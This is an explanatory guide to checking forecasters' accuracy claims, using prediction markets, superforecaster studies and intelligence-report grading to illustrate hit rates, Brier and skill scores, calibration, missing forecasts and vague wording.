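# How to check claims that a forecasting model is highly accurate

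## What "90% accurate" can mean

Companies, academics and forecasting platforms often describe a forecasting method with a single number, such as "90% accurate" at predicting elections, wars or new technologies. To check such a number, an auditor compares each forecast with what happened and asks how much of the agreement took skill. Meteorologists call this forecast verification and have argued over how to do it since the nineteenth century. Political scientists, economists and intelligence analysts now use many of the same tools.

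Kalshi is a US prediction market, an exchange whose contracts pay a dollar if a stated event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. On July 22, 2026, it opened a website of election odds for the November midterms. The company said in its press release, which Barchart ran as *Kalshi Launches First-Ever Midterms Hub Powered by the Wisdom of the Crowds*, that candidates favored by its markets in US elections since 2024 had won "roughly 9 times out of 10, even three months out". Breen noted in *Kalshi Turns Election Markets Into New Midterm Forecasting Hub* that Kalshi gave neither the underlying dataset nor a detailed method. The figure may well be right, but nobody outside the company can tell from the release exactly what it measures.

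### What an accuracy claim must state

To use an accuracy figure, a reader needs to know which forecasts it covers, what counts as a hit, how long before the outcome the forecasts were made, what score they have to beat, and who judged them.

A hit rate depends on which forecasts are counted. Kalshi's forecasts for "US elections since 2024" do not cover every race. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), the exchange offered markets on only 9% of congressional races in 2024, or roughly 40 seats. By August 2026, people had bet on 98% of the seats at stake, on at least one of three platforms. The share of congressional markets on these platforms that were about who would win a race fell from 92% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. The rest of the 2026 markets dealt with turnout, margins, endorsements and the like. A hit rate for "election markets" could therefore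 describe very different collections of questions, depending on the year and on what the company chose to include.

The word "favored" also needs a definition. In a two-way race it presumably means a price above 50 cents, but in a six-candidate primary the leader's price may be 35 cents. Kalshi's site sorted races into categories, including "toss-up". The release doesn't specify whether a toss-up with a leader at 51% was counted. Leaving such races out would raise the accuracy figure.

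Accuracy also depends on the horizon, the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) found that Kalshi's prices become more accurate as a market nears its close. Kalshi's phrase "even three months out" cannot apply to the general election of November 2024. The company won its court case over election contracts only that September, and an appeals court cleared the way for trading on October 2, about five weeks before the vote, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The three-month figure must rest on later races, presumably many of them primaries.

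An accuracy score should also be compared with a baseline. On the day of the launch, Breen reports, Kalshi's House map showed Democrats favored in 224 districts, Republicans in 204, and seven toss-ups. Someone who knew only how each district had voted last time could name the winner in most of those 428 seats. The claims of 98% that followed the midterms should be compared with the same baseline. Another possible baseline is the accuracy of other forecasters. A New York Times analysis, excerpted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that prediction markets did no better than poll-based election forecasts for most of the 2026 race, though they did better close to the vote.

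Kalshi scored its own forecasts. This is a modest concern for elections, because officials certify the winner. It is a serious concern when a forecaster predicts that "tensions will rise" in some region and then decides whether they did.

These choices can change an accuracy figure a lot. Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* (2025) studied more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. Markets predicted the outcome better than chance 78% of the time on Kalshi, 67% on Polymarket, its largest rival, and 93% on PredictIt. These figures differ in timing. According to a later abstract of the paper, the PredictIt figure is for the eve of the election, while the others are averages over all active political markets. The exchanges also covered different questions. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains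 that Kalshi and especially Polymarket also ran niche markets, such as those on a candidate's exact margin or whether a candidate would use a particular word in a speech, and that those markets did worst. Once Clinton and Huang accounted for the type of market, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly, although PredictIt stayed ahead.

Jack Such, Kalshi's head of media relations, argued in DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* that the researchers had used the wrong measure, the share of correct calls. He called calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, "the true way to measure accuracy". Yet in July 2026 Kalshi advertised a share of correct calls, with a calibration figure next to it. Such had a point about the share of correct calls, and his objection applies to a 90% figure as much as to a 78% one.

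### The measures

"90% accurate" usually refers to the hit rate, the share of forecasts that a judge counts as correct, but other measures have similar names. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather-forecasting specialists, gives an example using an invented year of daily rain forecasts. The forecasters say "rain" on 120 days and are right on 82 of them. They say "no rain" on 245 days and are right on 222. So 83% of all forecasts are correct. But the forecasters caught only 78% of the days on which rain fell (82 of 105), and meteorologists reserve the term "hit rate" for that share. Rain fell on 68% of the days for which they forecast it. A press office could truthfully report any of these three percentages. A person who said "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time. Such a rule, which requires no insight, is called a no-skill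 baseline. These baselines are usually based on the base rate, which is how often a given kind of outcome occurs in the group of cases under consideration.

A hit rate also ignores the probability a forecaster gave. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave Spencer Pratt, a reality-television personality, about a 75% chance of getting through the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026. He finished third, which a hit rate records as one miss, the same as if the forecast had been 51% or 99%. A 75% forecast should fail one time in four, so a single upset cannot show that it was wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, discuss the same problem in judging US intelligence reports. They object to the popular idea of an analyst's "batting average" because a probability can be nearly right or badly wrong, not just a hit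 or an out. They recommend scoring many estimates together with a measure that takes the stated probability into account. Over enough estimates, poor judgment becomes obvious even if some forecasts succeed by luck.

The commonest such measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not; the markets' 75% for Pratt scored about 0.56. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The error is squared so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted this because, as he complained in *Verification of Forecasts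 Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), forecasters under other schemes ended up "playing the system" instead of saying what they expected.

You still can't learn much from a raw Brier score, because some questions are easier than others. Suppose a share b of events happens, and a forecaster with no insight gives b as the probability every time. The forecaster scores (1 − b)² on each event that happens and b² on each of the others, for an average of b × (1 − b). That average is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.071 for predicting whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace, which has a one in thirteen chance. (Friedman and Zeckhauser use both examples but print 0.077 for the second, which is the probability of an ace, not the score.) Nobody can do better on average at either game, yet the card forecaster's score looks more than three times as good.

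A Brier score is hard to interpret without the base rate. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* reports a Brier score of 0.0581 for about 90,000 Polymarket predictions made twelve hours ahead, and calls it excellent under a rule of thumb that anything below 0.1 is "great". The post doesn't say what share of the contracts paid out. Someone who answered 6.2% to every question would score 0.058 in a pool where 6.2% of contracts pay out. Polymarket's traders may have done far better than someone using the same strategy on their own pool, but we can't tell from the score alone. Comparing it with sports betting lines, which score 0.18 to 0.22, doesn't help much either, because many games are close to even and therefore harder to predict.

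The skill score repairs this by measuring the improvement over a baseline as a share of the improvement possible:

Skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast ÷ Brier score of the baseline)

A skill score of 1 means the forecasts were perfect, 0 means they were no better than the baseline, and a negative score means they were worse. In Brier's own example, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% each time would have scored 0.42. The skill score is therefore 1 − 0.19 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.55. Brier added up the error for "rain" and the error for "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. Some writers still use his scale, so an auditor has to check which scale a published score uses before comparing it with another. The skill score is the same on both scales.

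An alternative, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 40% for the true outcome scores −0.92, and a forecast of 100% scores 0. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score rewards honesty, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more harshly, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the true outcome approaches zero.

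Kalshi's preferred measure is calibration. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. To test this, an auditor groups the forecasts into probability bands and compares each band with the outcomes. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, the top band, it rained only half the time. In its release, Kalshi cited a Washington Post analysis of hundreds of primary races in 2026, in which candidates priced between 70% and 80% won 75% of the time. That is a good result, but it covers only one band. Across the whole range, Bürgi and colleagues call Kalshi's prices relatively accurate but find a systematic favorite-longshot bias, a common pattern in betting where long shots win less often than their prices imply.

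Good calibration is worth having, but a forecaster also needs discrimination, the ability to give high probabilities to events that will happen and low ones to those that will not. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a meteorologist who predicts a 10% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains every tenth day. The meteorologist is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. In its release, Kalshi called calibration "the distinction between a real signal and a lucky guess", but this meteorologist would also pass a calibration test.

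If prices are calibrated, the share of favorites that win equals the favorites' average price. Kalshi's claims of calibration and a nine-in-ten hit rate therefore imply that its average favorite traded at around 90 cents. The hit rate was then high largely because most of the races had an obvious leader.

It also matters whether forecasts were made before or after the outcomes were known. Kalshi's prices existed before the votes, and anyone could have written them down. Many developers of forecasting models instead rely on a backtest, which tests the model on events whose outcomes are already known. Backtests are quick and inexpensive, and sometimes there is no alternative, but they can let information about the outcome reach the model before it makes its "forecast". This problem is called leakage.

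### A worked example

Suppose ten sitting legislators seek re-election in the kind of district where nine in ten usually succeed. Nine win and one loses. Ada had given each of them a 90% chance of winning, and Ben had given each 60%. Cleo had given each of the nine winners 97% and the loser 60%.

All three favored every incumbent, so each has a hit rate of 90% and could advertise it. Ada's Brier score is the average of nine squared errors of 0.01 and one of 0.81, which is 0.09. Ben has nine squared errors of 0.16 and one of 0.36, for a score of 0.18.

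| Forecaster | Hit rate | Brier score | Skill score against the 90% base rate | Skill score against a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Ben | 90% | 0.18 | −1.00 | 0.28 |
| Cleo | 90% | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

Ada is perfectly calibrated but has no skill, because she only repeated the base rate, which anyone could have looked up. Ben did worse than he would have by repeating the base rate. Only Cleo knew something about these particular races, and the hit rate doesn't show it. The last column shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Ada could truthfully claim to have removed 64% of the error compared with a coin flip, but a coin flip isn't a sensible baseline in districts like these.

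Ten races is also a very small sample. One more upset would have raised Ada's Brier score from 0.09 to 0.17, with no change in her method.

### The order of an audit

An auditor should do the checks in a fixed order, because a mistake in an early check makes the later ones unreliable. For example, even a careful comparison with a baseline is of little use if the forecaster chose which forecasts to hand over.

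1. Trace the figure to its source, and assemble the complete record: the dated list of every forecast made, including failed, withdrawn and unresolved ones.
2. Grade the outcomes again, using the resolution criteria, the rules set in advance for what counts as the forecast coming true and who decides.
3. Score the forecasts, score a no-skill baseline on the same events, and compare.
4. If any part of the record is a backtest, look for leakage.
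5. Work out how much of the remaining advantage luck could explain.
6. Try to reproduce the forecasts or, where the developer keeps the model secret, test it from outside on events that have not happened yet.
7. If the claim is about matching or beating experts or markets, check that both sides answered the same questions on the same dates.

Most of this depends on papers that only the forecaster holds, so the auditor should ask for them at the start, before anyone knows which answers will prove awkward:

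- the complete record, with the probability and the date of each forecast
- the resolution criteria as they stood on that date, with any later changes
- the name of whoever graded the outcomes, and the evidence they used
- the calculation behind the published figure, including any rule for leaving cases out
- for a model, its version history and the date at which its training data end

Kalshi's claim is easier to check than most because Such pointed to the company's open data, which an outsider can use to try the count. They would still need the list of races behind "nine in ten", the rule for calling a candidate favored, and the day Kalshi read each price.

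## Finding the source of the claim and the forecasts left out

Writers often copy accuracy figures from one another, and the account of who beat whom tends to change as they do. An auditor starts with the latest version of the claim and follows the citations back, noting for each version who made the forecasts, whom they beat, on which questions, when, and by what measure. The search should end at the forecasts themselves. If it ends at a remark by someone who never released the forecasts, nobody can check the figure.

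### The "30% better" claim

One of the best-known claims in political forecasting is that superforecasters are 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. It goes back to a tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for US intelligence, funded from 2010 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. Each year the team named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters".

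David Ignatius reported the figure in his Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* on November 1, 2013. Citing an unnamed participant in the project, he wrote that the top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better than the average" for government analysts with access to intercepted messages and other secrets. He didn't say how accuracy was measured, what dates the comparison covered or how many questions it included. "The average" could mean the typical analyst's score or the score of the analysts' combined forecast. The difference matters because a group's combined forecast is usually more accurate than its typical member's.

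Other writers passed the figure on. An essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute quoted Ignatius's sentence. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, says that superforecasters beat "CIA analysts", whom Ignatius never mentioned. Scholars also relied on secondhand accounts. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) says that the tournament's forecasts were more accurate than those of the analysts' own prediction market, citing only Tetlock's popular book.

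People who do cite a study usually name an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, a program manager at IARPA, and his colleagues. The consultancy Arb Research went back to that paper in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and found a much narrower result.

Goldstein and his colleagues compared analysts trading on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions between the fall of 2013 and the early summer of 2014. The market ran on a classified network and paid in points instead of money. Its error score, an average of daily Brier scores, was 0.23. The Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15, which is 34.7% lower when calculated from the unrounded scores.

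That method was a formula called All Surveys Logit. It combined the latest forecasts from selected ordinary forecasters and superforecasters who had answered the project's surveys, giving more weight to those with better past accuracy, more expertise and more promising results on psychological tests. It then pushed the combined probability toward 0% or 100%, a step called extremizing. Each forecaster usually knows only part of what the group knows, so a plain average tends to be too cautious. Squaring the odds, for example, turns an average of 70% into 84%.

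Goldstein and his colleagues picked this formula after the outcomes were known, from about twenty they had tried. They answered that several others came within 2% of it, so the late choice probably made little difference. A bigger problem is that they compared a carefully tuned formula with a plain market price. When the project's volunteers traded on their own prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. Arb's founders later put the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant, in IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023). A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Nobody knows how the analysts would have scored if someone had run their forecasts through the same formula.

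Mandel (2019) points out in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate...* that the analysts on the market volunteered, chose their own questions and decided when to update. Analysts writing ordinary intelligence reports can do little of this. Some of the volunteers may also have been working outside their field. One commenter on Arb's review imagined an expert on the Horn of Africa trying to forecast the price of the ruble.

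Arb's review wrongly credited the win to superforecasters until a reader objected that the formula had drawn on thousands of regular forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, then confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Mellers, Tetlock and their coauthors had already made the same error in a 2017 academic article, where they cited Goldstein's paper as showing that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by roughly 30%.

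The dates don't fit either, because fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, noted in a reply to Arb. They suggested that he may have seen the previous year's results, but they did not know. So the original source of the 30% figure is still an unnamed participant with unpublished numbers. The later 34.7% figure is also hard to check, because much of the information about the analysts' market is classified. Even Good Judgment does not know which 139 of that year's 161 tournament questions the analysts also answered.

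Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that no data compare superforecasters directly with the analysts' market, but they offer an indirect argument. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own prediction market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of All Surveys Logit on the same questions. All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% the year before, so a superforecaster market would probably have beaten it too. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) gives this some support, because it found that the advantage of elite forecasters over others was substantially larger than the difference between prediction markets and polls.

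This argument is reasonable, but it combines results from different years and questions. Failing to find a significant difference between two methods also doesn't prove that they are equally good. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a version closer to the evidence, in which the project, not its superforecasters, outperformed a prediction market of professional analysts "by 25 or 30 percent". Nothing in the public record shows how much better a typical superforecaster would do than a typical analyst.

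### Rebuilding the record

After finding the source, the auditor lists every forecast that the claim should cover. The forecaster's own list is a starting point, but it may leave out failures, so the auditor needs other records to compare it with:

- Web archives hold copies of a page from different dates, which show what the owner has since removed or reworded.
- Newsletters and client reports often carry issue numbers, and a gap in the numbers points to a missing issue. Clients may still have reports that the firm no longer shows anyone.
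- Interviews, talks and investor presentations contain forecasts that never reached the official list.
- Other people's screenshots and replies preserve deleted posts, though a screenshot is easy to fake and needs a second source.

The date on a web page is weak evidence because the page's owner can change it. A date the owner can't change, such as one from a web archive, a client's mail server or an exchange's trading log, is better.

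Even secretive organizations' forecasts can be checked this way if they cooperate. The blog post *Forecasting can be useful, but only if done well* (2014) describes how David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored more than 1,500 forecasts that one intelligence agency, presumably Canadian, had made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts were right about three-quarters of the time. Because the forecasts came from almost seven years of the agency's own output, a reader can give that figure more weight than a higher one based on a few chosen successes.

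### A deleted post in Wisconsin

In August 2026, Francesca Hong lost the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin to David Crowley by less than half a percentage point. Kalshi and Polymarket had given her about a 95% chance of winning, and polls had also pointed to an easy win. Polymarket then deleted a post on X that had put her chances at 96%, according to *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The post is still known because another user shared an image of it.

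Kalshi's founders defended the forecast. Luana Lopes Lara wrote that "5% is not 0%," and Tarek Mansour, the chief executive, said the price had implied about a one in 20 chance for the underdog.

A company can fairly say that one loss by a 95% favorite doesn't prove the price wrong. But about one in 20 such favorites should lose, and anyone with the full record can test that. In 200 such races, that means about ten losses. If 25 favorites lost, the prices were almost certainly too high. A company that excuses every upset this way without counting them has not shown that its prices are accurate.

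Deleting the post changed the record that people see when they judge Polymarket by its posts, though an auditor can still look up the market's unchanged prices separately. Suppose a company publishes 20 forecasts of 95%, and 19 come true. Its hit rate is 95%, and its Brier score is 0.0475. If it deletes the forecast that failed, its hit rate rises to 100% and its Brier score improves 19-fold, to 0.0025.

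Critics can be selective too. A Wall Street Journal article, excerpted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), pointed to surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. Grigera Naón adds Representative Thomas Massie, who lost his Kentucky primary in May after Kalshi had given him about a 75% chance of winning. But a list of upsets doesn't show how many favorites won in the same period. Friedman and Zeckhauser similarly argue that no one can judge the overall accuracy of intelligence agencies from official inquiries into their famous failures.

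### How much missing forecasts can matter

An auditor won't find every missing forecast, but can still calculate the lowest and highest possible hit rates. Suppose a firm reports 45 hits in 50 forecasts, or 90%, but the issue numbers on its client reports show that it made 120. If the other 70 forecasts were all misses, the hit rate was 37.5%, and if they were all hits, it was about 96%.

If all 70 failed, the firm had 45 hits in 120, or 37.5%. If all 70 came true, it had 115 hits in 120, or 95.8%. The true hit rate lies somewhere between the two. In general, for a firm that shows *h* hits among *n* forecasts and made *N* in all:

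h ÷ N ≤ true hit rate ≤ (h + N − n) ÷ N

The gap between the two bounds equals the share of forecasts that are missing, here 70 of 120, or 58 percentage points. The 90% claim could still be true, but only if the missing forecasts did about as well as the published ones, which is hard to believe if the firm chose which ones to publish. If 60% of the missing forecasts came true, the overall hit rate would be 72.5%.

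Finding even some of the missing forecasts can be enough to show whether the claim is true. If former clients supply 40 of the 70, and 22 of those came true, the firm has 67 known hits in 90 forecasts, with 30 still missing. Its hit rate across all 120 must then lie between 55.8% (if none of the last 30 came true) and 80.8% (if all of them did), so the 90% claim is false.

An auditor can also calculate how many forecasts could be missing before the claim might be false. If the firm published 50 forecasts and 45 were hits, its overall hit rate is certain to be at least 80% only if six or fewer forecasts are missing, because every missing forecast could be a miss. If the firm cannot say how many forecasts it made, the published hits guarantee almost nothing about its overall hit rate.

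### Choosing the measure afterward

A forecaster who publishes every forecast can still be selective by choosing how to measure accuracy after the results are in. FiftyPlusOne, a polling and forecasting website, released its midterm model on August 3, 2026. Its *Election forecast* (2026) gave Democrats an 85% chance of winning the House and a 55% chance of winning the Senate, and they won both. Three days after the vote, the site published *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster of 2026* (Morris, 2026). Its own first grading had carried a more modest headline, *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election, second in Senate* (Morris, 2026).

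Its place in the ranking depends on the measure:

| What the measure covers | Who graded it | FiftyPlusOne's place |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for individual House races | FiftyPlusOne | First |
| Probabilities for individual Senate races | FiftyPlusOne | Second, behind Silver Bulletin |
| Vote shares and control of the chamber, taken together | FiftyPlusOne | First in both chambers |
| Individual races over the whole campaign | The New York Times | First |
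| Individual races in the final days | The New York Times | Behind the prediction markets |

The third row doesn't seem to match the final Senate odds. FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats the highest chance of winning the House, at 98%, compared with 96% from Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's site. But for the Senate, Silver Bulletin gave them 82% and FiftyPlusOne gave them 79%. Silver Bulletin's Senate odds were closer to the result, so FiftyPlusOne's first place there is presumably based on its vote-share forecasts.

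Control of a chamber is also a poor test, because each chamber has only one outcome. Whichever forecaster was most confident in the winning side scores best. If Democrats had fallen short in the Senate, The Economist, which gave the parties about even odds of winning the chamber, would have scored better than FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin.

FiftyPlusOne admits that the markets did better on individual races in the final days, but says that early fall is "when it matters most". That is a reasonable argument, since campaigns are still deciding where to spend money then, but it would be stronger if the site had named its preferred period before the election. The site also says it gave Democrats better Senate odds than either market every day since August 1, which was two days before it released its model. The Times' ranking is better evidence than the site's own because the winner did not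 choose the measure.

Other forecasters used other measures. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, using forecasts from a single day for 16 of the 35 Senate races. The scores assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was not finished. McClure's *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (2026) ranks Polymarket ahead of Silver Bulletin's model on House races. Race to the WH's *How the House Forecast Works* advertises a hit rate of 97.24% over two earlier elections, the second best of nine forecasters.

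These statements can all be true. With so many forecasters and so many measures, several forecasters would come first on some measure by luck alone. If nobody chose the measure in advance, the auditor should compute and report every reasonable one, including those on which the forecaster did badly.

### Fixing the rules in advance

Forecasters can prevent most of these disputes by settling the rules before they start forecasting. The IARPA tournament did this for its main contest. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the intelligence agencies chose the questions, and the official measure was the Brier score, added up over time and over more than 200 questions. So a team could not drop a question that was going badly or switch to a more flattering measure.

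Outside a tournament, a forecaster can get similar protection by giving a third party a dated document in advance that lists the questions, the measure, the baseline and the day on which each forecast will count. A team that combines many people's forecasts should also name the formula it will use. If Goldstein and his colleagues had named theirs beforehand, nobody could have objected that they picked the best of twenty.

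A public timestamp proves that a forecast existed before the outcome. The simplest way to get one is to publish the forecast where others will archive it. A firm with confidential forecasts can instead publish a hash, which is a short code computed from the forecast file. If anyone edits the file, its hash changes. When the firm later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. But a firm could publish a thousand hashes and release only the files whose forecasts turned out well. To rule this out, it should number its forecasts in a single series and commit to releasing all of them by a stated date.

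Forecasters are most tempted to withdraw a question when they are about to be wrong, so a question should be void only for reasons listed in advance, such as a canceled election. Someone other than the forecaster should decide whether one of those reasons applies. Every other withdrawn forecast should stay in the record at its last stated probability. For example, a forecaster who gave a ceasefire an 80% chance and dropped the question when the talks collapsed would still receive a Brier score of 0.64 if the fighting continued.

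## Regrading forecasts with vague or movable criteria

An auditor who has the complete record still has to decide which forecasts came true. If the wording is vague, honest people can disagree about whether a forecast came true, and forecasters who grade their own work can choose the more favorable grade. The remedy is to have other people regrade the forecasts under rules that the forecaster can't change.

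### How wording protects a forecast

In 2006 the private intelligence firm Stratfor forecast that the crisis over Iran's nuclear program "likely will result in Tehran eventually backing down". *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) gives this sentence as an example of a forecast that is hard to grade. The word "eventually" sets no deadline, so the forecast can always come true later. "Backing down" has no threshold, so if the two sides signed a settlement, each could say that the other had backed down. In one experiment, readers' interpretations of "likely" ranged from 30% to 80%.

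The table shows five common faults, with a sample sentence for each and a version that an auditor could grade.

| Fault | Sample sentence | How it avoids failing | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date | "The airline will go bankrupt." | It may still happen. | "The airline will file for bankruptcy by December 31, 2027." |
| No threshold | "Electric cars will become common in Spain." | The forecaster decides what "common" means. | "At least 40% of new cars registered in Spain in 2028 will be fully electric, according to official figures." |
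| No stated probability | "A ceasefire is likely this spring." | If the talks fail, "likely" never meant "certain". | "There is a 70% chance that both governments will sign a ceasefire by May 31, 2027." |
| Partial credit | "The prime minister will lose the 2027 election and leave politics." | If only half of it happens, the forecaster was "mostly right". | Two forecasts, each with its own probability: one about the election and one about leaving parliament by a set date. |
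| Reinterpretation | "By 2010 computers will disappear." | "Disappear" can mean "get smaller". | "By the end of 2010, fewer than half of US households will own a desktop or laptop, according to the Census Bureau." |

The last sample is a real forecast, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil made at the TED conference in February 2005. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, noted that it looks like a success if "disappear" means that phones, tablets and cars would take over many of the computer's functions. But smartphones and pocket computers were on sale well before 2005, so on that reading the forecast had already come true when Kurzweil made it. An auditor can test any generous reading by checking whether the forecast, read that way, was already true when it was made.

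Sometimes a forecaster's admirers reinterpret the forecast. The designer Buckminster Fuller once predicted in an interview a new accounting system for wealth, which he thought was really about energy. Some people now say he foresaw Bitcoin, because computers use energy to produce it. The blogger Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of several well-known futurists, checked the interview and found that Bitcoin doesn't come close to what Fuller described.

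Forecasters can regrade their own vague forecasts favorably without being dishonest. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, suspect that analysts who wrote that something "may occur" remember having meant "probably" if it happened and "probably not" if it didn't. They cite research by Philip Tetlock in which political experts remembered their probabilities as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to what had happened than they really were.

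Some forecasters defended vague wording to Lehner and colleagues, arguing that strict criteria would stop them from saying what they mean and that numbers suggest a precision they don't have. "Backing down" does convey that Iran would accept an outcome it didn't want, which a list of treaty terms could miss. But Stratfor could have kept the phrase and added a test: "We see a 70% chance that Iran will suspend uranium enrichment for at least six months, starting before the end of 2007, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency."

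### A procedure for regrading

For old forecasts it is too late to fix the wording, so the auditor has to supply the missing criteria as fairly as possible.

1. Copy every forecast from the original text, with its date, and keep the vague ones. If a sentence makes two claims, split it, and write down the rule for splitting before anyone starts grading.
2. Write the criteria without looking at the outcomes. Use the meaning that a reader would have given the words at the time. Nobody can forget how a famous event turned out, so it helps if the person writing the criteria doesn't know the subject well.
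3. Give the claims to at least two graders who work separately. They should see the event and the period, but not who made the forecast or whether that person expected the event to happen.
4. Report how often the graders agreed before they discussed their answers.
5. Let them answer "cannot be judged", and publish the hit rate with those forecasts left out, counted as misses and counted as hits.

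The raw agreement rate can look better than it is. Two graders who each mark 90% of forecasts as true, entirely at random, will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If these two graders agreed on 91% of the forecasts, kappa would be only 0.5.

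The hit rate also depends on how the auditor counts forecasts that can't be judged. Suppose graders find that 60 of 100 forecasts came true and 15 failed, and they can't judge the other 25. The hit rate is 80% if the auditor leaves those 25 out, 60% if they count as misses and 85% if they count as hits. Counting them as misses removes the reward for being vague, but it is harsh on a forecaster who wrote clearly about something governments keep secret. The auditor should therefore also say why the graders couldn't decide.

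### Scoring intelligence reports

Many intelligence analysts told Lehner and colleagues that their accuracy couldn't or shouldn't be measured. They said that they rarely make definite forecasts and that the truth often stays unclear. A good warning may also lead a government to prevent the predicted event. Lehner and colleagues replied that these difficulties make self-assessment less trustworthy, which is a reason to measure accuracy more carefully. They also proposed scoring large collections of forecasts, where a few doubtful cases matter less.

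Their method, developed at the research organization MITRE, assigns numbers to vague forecasts by asking readers what the text implies. In the 2012 study they applied it to 14 documents about the Middle East, Africa and terrorism. Nine came from Stratfor and three from the defense publisher Jane's. The other two were the declassified key judgments of National Intelligence Estimates, which combine the views of several US intelligence agencies.

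The researchers extracted 237 predicted events, keeping the original wording, however vague. They left out events that depended on another event happening first. Between three and six readers wrote down the probability that the document seemed to give each event, regardless of their own beliefs, and the researchers averaged the answers. Separate raters, either subject experts or document researchers, judged whether each event had happened. They saw neither the document nor the probabilities, and they could answer "I don't know".

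One of the estimates, for example, said that outside actors were not likely to be a major driver of violence in Iraq. One reader interpreted this as an 80% chance that they would not be, another as an 85% chance, and a third declined to answer. One rater judged that outside actors had been a major driver, and the other couldn't say. The researchers accepted a single rater's answer if nobody contradicted it, so they recorded the forecast event as false. Another forecast concerned whether Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. The readers' probabilities were 70%, 30% and 50%, and the raters disagreed about what had happened, so the researchers didn't grade it.

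The researchers could settle the outcome of 187 events: 115 had happened and 72 had not. They could not judge the remaining 50, or 21%. When two raters both gave a definite answer, they agreed 79% of the time. About 61% of the settled events had happened, so two raters guessing at that rate would have agreed about 53% of the time. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.56, which is respectable for such material, but the grade given to any single forecast could easily be disputed.

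The documents were fairly well calibrated. The implied probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 11 percentage points on average. For example, of the 51 events that readers put at about 90%, 41 (80%) happened.

The forecasts did badly on another measure, the average gap between probability and outcome. Their average gap was 0.356, while always saying 50% would have scored 0.5. Lehner and colleagues think this measure is unfair to such documents, because the writers leave out obvious forecasts and mostly write about things they expect to happen. As a result, 61% of the implied probabilities were between 70% and 90%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only 75% forecasts would have an average gap of 0.375 (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75). An auditor working from published reports can expect the same problem.

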